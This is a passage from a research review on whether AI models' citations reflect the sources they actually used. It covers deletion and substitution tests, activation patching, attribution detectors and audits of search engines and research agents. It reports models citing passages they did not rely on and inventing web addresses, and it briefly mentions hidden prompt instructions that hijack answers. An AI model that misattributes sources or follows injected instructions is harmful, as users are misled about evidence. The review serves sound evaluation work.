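A page's formatting can also affect how often a model cites it, though formatting has little to do with evidence. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) studied 113 pairs of web pages that appeared to support the same fact. For one page in each pair, they prepared a version in continuous prose and a version with headings, short paragraphs and lists or a table. They then had GPT-5.4 write the answer again with one version or the other, keeping the rest of the search results the same. On average, the structured version received half a citation more per answer than the prose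 version. The total number of citations did not rise, and the competing page lost almost none. One page about passport rules received no citations as prose and three or four in the structured version.

The two versions differed slightly in wording, so layout may not be the only cause. The experiment also did not establish that layout affects whether a page gets cited at all. But both versions contained the same facts, so the number of citations a page receives is a poor measure of how much the answer depended on that page.

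The same experiment shows why the planting test needs a control when run on commercial models. Selvam and Ghosh generated answers again from identical inputs, and whether a page was cited changed in 15 per cent of cases. Khan and Bhuyan could assume their control would show no changes because their model always gave the same output for the same input. With GPT-5.4, a passage could gain a citation by chance, and a tester who ran only the planted version might attribute the citation to the planted words.

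### Interpreting an answer that resists a false edit

As with the altered leakage figure, a model that keeps the original value after an edit may still have read the passage and rejected the false value. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model sometimes described such a conflict in its answer, but other models may resolve these conflicts without mentioning them.

Older results on larger models make this more plausible. *ClashEval* (2024) gave models passages that conflicted with their own answers, without asking for citations. When only the model's own answer was right, Claude Opus kept it in 58.5 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 32.7 per cent. When only the passage was right, both models switched to its answer about 90 per cent of the time, which they could not have done if they simply ignored passages. The substitution test would attribute many of Claude Opus's correct refusals to switch to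 memory, although the model was apparently weighing the passage against its own answer.

Editing a passage also reveals little about how the model produced its original answer, because the edit creates a conflict that was not there before. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could give the value without any passages, and in 191 of them it followed the false passage. The model therefore usually defers to passages that conflict with its memory, but it may still have answered some of those questions from memory when there was no conflict. The measured rate could be too low as well as too high.

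Finally, the label applies to only one value in a sentence. One question was who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. After the researchers changed the film's date to 1952, the model wrote that Jerry Reed played the part and put the true date, 1977, in brackets. Under the protocol, this counts as a claim from memory. But the question was about the actor, and the model may well have taken his name from the passages it cited.

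### Removing the cited passage

Command R+ is the only model in the planting and substitution experiments with more than 15 billion parameters, and it dates from 2024. Researchers have tested some larger and newer models with a simpler intervention, deleting the evidence that the model cited as the basis for its answer.

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) asked models questions that require linking facts from several passages, and had them list the passages they used. They then removed one passage, where possible one that was on the model's list and known to contain relevant evidence. GPT-5.2's share of correct answers fell from 69 to 48 per cent, and Qwen-3 8B's from 58.5 to 28.5 per cent. When they instead added a second copy of the passage, accuracy changed little or not at all. The models had evidently depended on many of the passages they listed.

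The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the prompt told the models to answer only from the passages provided. In one case, Qwen-3 correctly gave the population of a county in Kansas, but answered "Unknown" after the article about the county was removed. A model that knew the figure might also have answered "Unknown" because it was following the instruction.

A model may also have used a passage even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged. For 51 questions with at least two supporting passages, Jain and Vedam removed each of two passages separately and then both together. In seven cases, the model still answered correctly after either removal alone but failed when both passages were gone. In one of these cases, about the *Animorphs* books, the model needed only one of two articles to answer correctly, and without both it named a different series. Someone who deleted only one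 passage at a time would wrongly conclude that the model needed neither article.

Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, added a control to the deletion test. Their agent ran on a Mistral model with 119 billion parameters and explored a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and other entities with linked text. The researchers left out questions that the model could answer without the graph, which reduced the chance that it was relying on memory. The agent answered 19 of the remaining 25 questions correctly. It answered 9 correctly after the researchers removed the entities it had cited, and 21 after they removed the same number of uncited items at random. Many of the citations therefore probably pointed to evidence that the agent needed.

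The agent typically visited about twelve entities and cited two. Its score fell from 19 correct answers to 17 when Terrenzi and colleagues removed everything except the cited entities, and also when they removed only the entities it had visited but not cited. They conclude that uncited parts of the graph influenced its answers. This is plausible for an agent that has to find its way from one entity to the next, but a two-question drop is weak evidence, since random removal had raised the score by two. Stricter versions of the agent provide better evidence. One that had to submit its evidence before answering fell from 20 correct answers to 7 when only its cited entities remained.

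## Detecting unused citations from inside the model

The tests in the previous section require changing the passages and running the model again. That is too slow for a deployed assistant, which would need to spot a suspect citation as soon as it writes one. Researchers have looked for signs of unused citations in the model's internal calculations and in the probabilities it gives to each word. Companies rarely expose either for their commercial models, so the studies below use open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

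### How activation patching works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which processes each word's information separately and seems to store many of the facts learned in training. The numbers these parts produce are called activations. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to find which parts affect a particular behaviour.

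*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the output of one part with the saved version. If the model now leans towards "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every part gives a rough map of where the model handles that information.

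Whether a check looks important can depend on the direction of copying. Suppose a model cites a document only if two internal checks both succeed. Copying a failed version of either check into a successful run stops the citation, so both look important. Copying just one successful check into a run where both failed changes nothing, so neither looks important.

Patching can only find parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If researchers ask which country Angela Merkel leads in one prompt and which country Joe Biden leads in the other, patching can find the parts that distinguish the two people. It will miss any part that establishes that the answer should be a country, because that part does the same thing in both runs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that results can also depend on how researchers alter the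 prompt and measure the effect.

### What triggers a citation in one model

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching to study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides whether to add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with a distractor. The prompt told the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." and the distractor was a sentence of the same structure and length about something else.

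After the answer, the model could open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured its preference as the difference D between the scores it gave these two characters, and expressed the effect of each patch as

effect = (D after patching − D with distractor) / (D with relevant document − D with distractor)

For example, if D is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the distractor, a patch that raises it from −2 to 1 has an effect of 0.5, meaning it restores half of the preference for citing.

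The earliest step they found was matching names between the document and the question. The feed-forward network in the first layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and later parts of the model pass the result to "Uganda" in the question. Swapping the activations at that word between the two runs could restore or break the citation, even though the question is identical in both. The activations there apparently record whether the name has already appeared in the document.

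Many attention heads and feed-forward networks in layers 10 to 20 then contribute. Corrupting a single head in layer 15 removed more than 60 per cent of the preference for citing, but restoring any one head alone never recovered most of it, and typically recovered 10 to 30 per cent. This is what one would expect if several conditions must hold before the model cites. Components in later layers then raise the score of the opening bracket relative to the full stop.

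Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names, and that it may run in parallel with answering instead of depending on it. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors in citing, though they had expected it to be central.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it may seem. Only one of the two documents mentioned Uganda, so patching would pick up any part of the model that responds to the name. A model that read the answer carefully from the document would also need to check that the document was about the right country. A distractor such as "Entebbe is a town in Uganda" would have been a better test, because it contains the name but not the answer. The researchers also did not map how the model produces its answers, as they acknowledge, so they could not check how far the two processes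 overlap.

They then tried to correct citation errors by strengthening or weakening the parts they had identified. Multiplying the outputs of citation-promoting parts by 1.2 restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. For the parts needed for citing, multiplying the outputs by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents, with a small loss of accuracy. But when they strengthened a combined set of parts across the whole question set, both correct and spurious citations increased. The intervention seems to change the model's overall tendency to cite more than its ability to cite only when it should.

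It also did little for harder questions. On 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, the model at first cited exactly the required documents 0.1 per cent of the time. Strengthening the same parts raised this to 2.4 per cent. The number of questions with both a correct answer and exactly the right citations rose from 4 to at most 124, or 1.8 per cent. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the scoring missed references in a different format, such as "from Document 1".

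These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the patching used questions and documents that followed a single sentence template. The study also doesn't provide a test for unused citations. A support checker could catch the spurious citations it removed, because they were to irrelevant documents. The study did not include known cases in which the model cited a supporting document it had not used.

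In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) built a detector from internal activity, partly using the same model, but it looks for citations that don't support the claim. They measured how much attention the model paid to the documents and how strongly its feed-forward networks changed the result as it wrote each citation. The best version reached an AUROC of 0.737 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and about a third of the citations it flagged were unsupported. Feed-forward activity was stronger for supported citations. If that activity reflects recall from memory, as the researchers assume, then recall often accompanies a good citation and doesn't show that the model ignored the source.

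### Removing passages and measuring the effect

Context attribution estimates how much each part of the prompt contributed to an answer. The simplest method, leave-one-out, applies the deletion test described earlier to one passage at a time. It needs one extra run per passage and can miss evidence that appears in two passages.

ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many passages or sentences at once:

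1. Choose a random subset of the sentences in the prompt and delete the rest.
2. Calculate the probability p that the model would still write the original answer, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
3. Repeat this with different subsets, typically 32 to 256 times.
4. Fit an equation that predicts the result by adding up a weight for each sentence that was kept. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero.

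The weights are the attribution scores. In one example about Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to identify the two most influential sentences in a 98-sentence prompt. ContextCite can also find malicious instructions that have hijacked an answer. When the researchers hid such instructions in the prompt, it ranked them as the most influential text more than 95 per cent of the time.

Unused citations are harder to detect because the model may also have memorised the same claim. Trinh and colleagues tested this by training models on a set of computer security documents. They then built prompts that each contained three passages from those documents and three from documents left out of that training. They adapted ContextCite and three other attribution methods to label each passage as already learned or new. The best method was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.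 The methods therefore could not distinguish learned passages from new ones, and the test did not measure which passages the model used for a given answer.

### Comparing probabilities with and without passages

Another approach removes all the passages and measures how much the probability of a particular word or number changes. Suppose an assistant writes that Aldermoor loses 18 per cent of its water. Software can run the same answer through the model twice, with and without the passages, and record the probability of "18" each time. If the probability falls from 0.90 with the passages to 0.02 without them, the passages probably supplied the figure. If it falls only to 0.85, the model could have produced the figure without them.

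Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods, including several versions of this one, on answers from six models. They took the labels from their substitution experiment, in which they put a false value in the passages and counted a claim as coming from memory if the model still gave the original value. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, there were 35 claims from memory and 391 from the passages, so an AUROC of 0.78 means that the method put about 10,700 of the 13,685 possible pairs in the right order.

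| What the method measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in probabilities at the disputed word or number, with and without passages (two methods) | 0.79 and 0.79 |
| The same comparison over the whole sentence (two methods) | 0.70 and 0.67 |
| Effect of removing passages or keeping only some of them (four methods) | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether any passage entails the claim | 0.51 |
| TrustMargin, which weighs memory against retrieved evidence | 0.46 |

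One of the top two methods uses entropy, which is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one next word and high when it spreads the probability over many. The other measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. The four methods based on removing or isolating passages include leave-one-out and the two rewards from SelfCite. ContextCite scored 0.51 in a separate run on Qwen2.5-7B.

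Looking at the disputed word helps because the rest of the sentence gives little information about where the value came from. However, the researchers knew which number to examine because they had chosen it for the substitution. A deployed detector would have to check every number in the answer. When the researchers did this with Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

The averages also include the smallest model, which had only six claims from memory and one of the highest scores. Without it, the entropy method averages 0.77. The researchers ran the original software only for ContextCite. For the other published methods, they re-created what each one measures, so the table compares types of evidence better than it compares products.

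Probabilities measured only with the passages present were almost useless, with AUROCs close to 0.5 on most models. Abbas and colleagues explain that once a supporting passage is in the prompt, the model gives the value a high probability whether the value came from its training or from the passage.

### Why the entailment checks failed

Entailment models did no better than guessing at telling apart claims that a language model made from memory and claims that it based on the passages. Abbas and colleagues say the cause is structural, because a language model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written, so the citation passes a support check.

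That can't explain this result, because no edited passage still contained the original value. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value in none of the 35 cases from memory, but in 96.5 per cent of the cited claims that came from the passages. Searching the cited passage for the claimed number would therefore have given an AUROC of about 0.98. The entailment model reached 0.53 on the cited passages. It gave low scores to both groups, and its average score was higher for claims the passages contradicted (0.33) than for claims with the same value as the passages (0.21).

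More likely, the checkers missed a changed number in a passage that otherwise matched the claim, a known weakness of such models. The false dates may also have made some edited passages inconsistent, lowering the scores of claims that followed them. Abbas and colleagues got similar results with three more entailment models, but they did not try a model judge, which might have detected the mismatch.

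Their structural argument still holds for ordinary use, where nobody has edited the passages. A model that remembers a correct date can cite a passage containing the same date without using it, and even a perfect support checker would accept the citation. The experiment did not test this case. A better checker would have done well on the edited passages but still could not have detected unused citations in normal answers.

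### What a model knew and what it used

The best method in the comparison has a similar limitation, because comparing probabilities shows what the model could have written without the passages, not how it arrived at its answer. A model that gives "Berlin" a high probability without any passages may still have taken the answer from a passage when one was available.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this explanation. After the substitution, the model kept 13.2 per cent of the 220 values it could produce without passages, but 2.9 per cent of the 205 it could not. It was therefore more than four times as likely to answer from memory when it knew the fact. Among the claims it already knew, the AUROC of the entropy method fell from 0.78 to 0.65. A detector is most needed for these claims, since they include 29 of the 35 that came from memory.

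Inspecting a model's internal activations doesn't necessarily reveal whether it used a cited source. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared activations with and without a passage in nine models. From the differences, they could tell whether the passage had probably been in the model's training data, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.95. They state that this does not certify which source the model used for a particular answer. The passages dated from either before March 2017 or after February 2018, so the method may also have picked up differences between older and newer text.

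Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring use. They created prompts in which a model could get a name only from memory or only from the passage. They deleted the name from the passage if the model could recall it and left it in otherwise. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to distinguish the two situations. The best probes reached an F1 of about 0.96 on new examples from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Classifiers given only the text reached 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain only part of the result.

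A citation checker needs to work when a model could answer from either memory or the passage. Brink and colleagues tested the probe on such questions, and it attributed 87 per cent of the answers to the passage. They argue that the probe is therefore not just detecting whether the model knows the fact. This is a fair inference, but there was no independent record of which source the model had used, so the 87 per cent could be wrong.

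Two other tests give reason for caution about the probe. When passages contradicted the model's memory, so that the answer showed whether the model had relied on the passages or its memory, the probe's F1 was between 0.77 and 0.81. When the researchers placed the right answer in an unrelated passage, its F1 fell to 0.72. The probe may partly be detecting that the answer appears somewhere in the prompt, which is usually true when a citation supports the claim, whether or not the model used the cited source. Still, these results are evidence against a broad claim that nothing useful can be measured once the passages are in the prompt. Abbas and colleagues tested only output probabilities, and they acknowledge that activations could contain more information.

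### When a warning is worth giving

A detector can rank claims fairly well and still give too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims came from memory, and a detector catches half of them while wrongly flagging 15 per cent of the rest. Those rates are plausible for an AUROC of 0.78. The detector flags 40 claims correctly and 138 wrongly, so its precision, the share of flags that are right, is only 22 per cent. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it measures how often the detector ranks a random claim from memory above a random claim of the other kind, which doesn't depend on how rare claims from memory are.

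Abbas and colleagues give a rule for when flagging is worthwhile. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed claim from memory cost c. If p is the detector's precision, a flag is right with probability p and saves c, and it is wrong with probability 1 − p and costs 1. The average gain per flag is

p × c − (1 − p) = p(1 + c) − 1

This is positive only if p is greater than 1 / (1 + c). When the two errors are equally harmful, c is 1 and precision must exceed 0.5. The highest precision in the experiment was 0.45, for Qwen2.5-14B. Out of 100 flags at that precision, 45 would correct a misleading citation and 55 would cast doubt on a sound one, for a net loss of 10. Even the 0.45 came from a favourable set of claims, in which about one in five was from memory.

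The assumption that a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful is debatable. A false alarm only leads someone to check a good citation, while a miss leaves a false impression of where the claim came from. At a precision of 0.45, flagging becomes worthwhile once a miss is about 1.2 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is three times as harmful, precision has to exceed only 0.25, and the same 100 flags produce a net benefit equivalent to avoiding 80 false alarms.

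The other models had lower precision, so the choice of costs helped them less. When misses were three times as costly, the best flagging policy reduced total costs by 32 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B, 7 per cent for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, and gave no benefit for the other three. Qwen2.5-14B also had the largest reduction, 46 per cent, but only when misses were five times as costly and the system flagged 35 per cent of all claims.

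## Audits of deployed search engines and research agents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave a model a fixed set of passages. A commercial search engine or research agent also has to find its own sources on the live web. Researchers audit these products by sending them questions, saving the answers and checking whether the cited pages support the claims. This reveals little about whether the model used those pages to produce its answer, because outsiders usually can't change which sources the model receives or look inside it.

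### Early audits

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, sent 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that write cited answers. The queries ranged from past Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. They collected the answers in February and March 2023, and 34 paid annotators used the "According to P, s" test to check the sentences against the cited pages. The table gives citation recall, the share of sentences that their citations support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their sentences.

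| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% |

YouChat often gave no citations, which pulled the average recall down. The other three engines averaged 65 per cent. The standard was also demanding, since Liu and colleagues expected a source for every statement about the world, even obvious ones such as "The Pope is Catholic". Recall was lower on harder questions, at 44.3 per cent for the exam essays compared with 58.5 per cent for Google searches that a passage of Wikipedia answers.

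The engines with the most precise citations had the answers that annotators found least helpful. The correlation was −0.96, but it rests on only four engines. For example, when Bing Chat was asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution from its sources. The citations supported these statements, even though none of them answered the question.

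An early medical audit, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), introduced an automatic checker called SourceCheckup. Without web search, GPT-4 gave working links only about 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4 with search did better, but many of its statements still lacked support. Doctors reviewed 110 statements that the checker had rejected as unsupported and agreed with it on 105. They saw only rejected statements, so their review shows that the checker's rejections were reliable, but not how many unsupported statements it accepted.

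In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave each tool 200 excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that a Google search could trace within its first three results. Overall, the tools answered more than 60 per cent of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers. Grok 3's answers to the 200 queries included 154 citations that led to error pages.

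The 60 per cent figure comes from a test of whether the tools could trace a given text to its source, so it does not measure how often their claims were unsupported. A tool could do badly on this test and still cite its own search results well when answering a question. Some of the publishers had also blocked the tools' web crawlers. In those cases the researchers expected the tools to decline to answer, but most guessed.

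### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are short answers with links that Google shows above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the overviews into claims and compare each claim with the text of every page its overview cited, which produced 98,020 verdicts.

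| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page covers it | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0 per cent of claims. In one "incorrect" case, an overview stated that Artemis II orbits the Moon, but according to the cited text it would loop around the Moon without going into orbit.

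Some of these failures come from the method. The software didn't read social media or video pages, and 5,658 of the failed claims were in overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the failure rate would be 5.3 per cent. That rate is too low, because some of the claims contradict a page the software did read, and a supporting video would not remove the contradiction. Excusing only the "omitted" claims gives a rate of about 6.7 per cent. Only 48 per cent of claims in the climate category passed, largely because weather forecasts had changed by the time the software saved the cited pages.

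Other errors would lead the audit to undercount failures. Two annotators checked 100 verdicts, and the final human labels matched 98 of them. The other two verdicts were too lenient. The sample included only 20 of the nearly 83,000 "clear" verdicts, and one of those 20 was wrong, so the number of missed failures is uncertain. In a separate sample of 100 overviews, the software that extracted the claims missed about 17 per cent of the facts, so nobody checked them.

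Health had the highest pass rate of any category, at 94.8 per cent of claims, but it contained only 74 overviews. A larger study of health questions gave a much worse result. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues submitted 3,611 questions to Google in September 2026, taken from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Google returned an overview for 96.4 per cent of them. The HallOumi classifier could check 12,175 cited statements and classified 47.1 per cent as supported.

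Human coders accepted 67 of 100 sampled statements as supported, while HallOumi accepted 54. Correcting for HallOumi's errors raised the estimated share of supported statements to 56.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 45 to 69. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Another 20.8 per cent of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation.

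Agnoli and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. The grades for accuracy and completeness barely correlated with the share of supported statements (0.01). Overviews without citations scored about the same as those with them (40.4 and 39.2 per cent). The researchers suggest that Google's model may answer from its weights or look for citations afterwards, but acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations from others, such as outdated sources. The classifier could check only 3.5 statements per overview on average and got about a fifth of its verdicts wrong, so the support rate for any single overview is very noisy, which would also weaken the correlation.

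### Long research reports

Deep research agents search the web many times and then write a report, often with dozens of citations. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine search engines and research agents, with results as of 27 August 2025. They used a model judge to compare every statement with every source the product listed. They counted a statement as unsupported if none of the listed sources backed it, including sources the answer did not cite for that statement. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

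| Product and mode | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat, deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. The unsupported rate covers only statements that the judge considered relevant to the question, about 7 of the 30 in an average Perplexity report. If 97.5 per cent of those lacked support, most reports contained no supported relevant statements. Yet the average report had about six citations, and more than half were accurate. The accurate ones would have to be attached mainly to statements the judge considered irrelevant, which, according to the paper, are typically introductions and conclusions without factual content.

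The judge's verdicts also had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels on 100 test cases, and the paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3 per cent, ten points below the figure in its table. The exact percentages may therefore be unreliable, but GPT-5's deep research mode leads by enough that it would probably still be ahead after allowing for a good deal of error.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, compared 14 models on research questions. The researchers, who work at the consulting firm PwC, ran the models in a research agent with web search instead of testing finished products. They drew 130 questions from two existing benchmarks and applied three checks to each citation:

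- **Link works:** the address returns a readable page.
- **Relevant content:** a model judge finds that the page is on the same topic as the claim.
- **Fact check:** a model judge finds that the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the claim.

| Model | Produced a cited report | Working links | Pages on topic | Fact checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
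| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
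| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of pages were on topic, but only 39 to 77 per cent of citations passed the fact check. A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page would miss most of the failures.

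The researchers' counting method probably makes the fact-check scores too low. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, their software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a model writes "Aldermoor has struggled with leaks for years. The company has hired more engineers. Leaks took about 18 per cent of the town's water in 2024", with one citation at the end to an annual report that supports only the last sentence. The software tests all three sentences against the report, so the score is 33 per cent. This score combines missing citations and wrong ones. Liu and colleagues measure them separately, so the same passage would have a recall of 33 per cent but a precision of 100 per cent, because its one citation is correct.

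The software also tests each citation separately, so when a sentence needs two pages to support it, both citations can fail. The judge had to give a zero if the page contradicted the claim or didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain.

Long sources may have caused further failures. For the relevance check, the software cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't mention a cut for the fact check, but its published algorithm passes the same page content to both. If both checks used the shortened text, the judge could not have confirmed a figure on page 112 of an annual report.

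All the verdicts came from model judges. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of them to calibrate the fact check, but don't report how often the reviewers agreed. Judges can also be too lenient. The 15 researchers described earlier rejected many claims that a judge had accepted, so the true rates may not be higher.

The number of questions is also unclear. Success rates of 83.3, 93.3, 96.7 and 16.7 per cent can't come from 130 questions, because no whole number of successes gives them. All four are possible with 30 questions or a multiple of 30. If each model answered 30, Pixtral Large's scores come from five reports.

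### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, the agent could make before writing. The table shows the share of claims that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
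| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4 fell by 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 22. At every depth, more than 92 per cent of links worked and more than 92 per cent of pages were on topic. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, because the models kept finding suitable pages but became worse at matching facts to them.

The scoring rules may also explain the lower score. An agent that searches more may write longer reports, in which more sentences share each citation and there are more specific claims to check. Either change would lower the score even if the model matched facts to pages as well as before.

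The samples may also be small. The paper doesn't give the number of claims behind each percentage, but GPT-5.4's starting score of 78.6 per cent matches 11 passes out of 14. If the score does rest on 14 claims, the true value could be anywhere from about 52 to 92 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6's scores on all three checks fit 39 claims at 10 calls, 49 at 50 calls and 47 at 70 calls. Multiples of any of these sample sizes would also fit.

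GPT-5.4's two sets of results don't match well either. It passed 47.7 per cent of its fact checks in the main comparison, where the commercial models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, but scored lower in the depth experiment at every limit of 10 or more calls.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Ma and colleagues found that support fell as they added medical abstracts to the prompt, which fits the overload explanation. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that unsupported statements made up 23 to 47 per cent of answers from the ordinary search modes of You.com and Perplexity, and a far larger share of those services' deep research reports. For GPT-5, however, the share was lower in deep research (12.5 per cent) than in web search (58.9 per cent). More searching probably makes citations harder to get right, but the design of the agent seems to matter at least as much.

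### References that do not exist

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked whether the web addresses that ten models and agents cited in answers to 100 research questions opened. If an address failed to open, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. They classed the address as stale if there was a copy and as hallucinated if there was none.

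Between 5 and 18 per cent of addresses failed to open. The share that were hallucinated by this definition ranged from 3.0 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent. For four OpenAI models with search, none of the dead addresses had a saved copy. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were composing addresses instead of copying them from search results, though each model had only about 20 to 35 dead addresses.

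The rates could be too high or too low, although the researchers call them a conservative lower bound. A real page that the archive never saved would count as hallucinated, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote, and this would make the rates too high. An invented address that opens anyway, for example because the site redirects it to the home page, would make them too low.

They also report that research agents invent 10.7 per cent of the web addresses they give, compared with 4.8 per cent for models with a simple search function. The difference comes entirely from Gemini's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5 per cent of its addresses.

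Dead links are easier to fix than unsupported claims, because software can test a link without understanding the page. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another passage in the paper puts GPT-5.1's rate of hallucinated addresses after correction at 1.8 per cent, which is inconsistent with the 0.6 per cent figure. The tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20 per cent of links, often because a site blocked automated visits or charged for access. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

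A model could pass this test by replacing a dead link with any page that opens. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 article on health misinformation, a displayed citation often shows only that the source exists. It takes separate checks to establish whether the source supports the claim and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose.

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined its 45 references. Only five accurately identified a real source. Another 28 seemed to refer to a real source but had a wrong title and often a wrong author or date, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, concluded that the report's writers had probably used an AI tool, because a person would be unlikely to paraphrase nearly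 every title.

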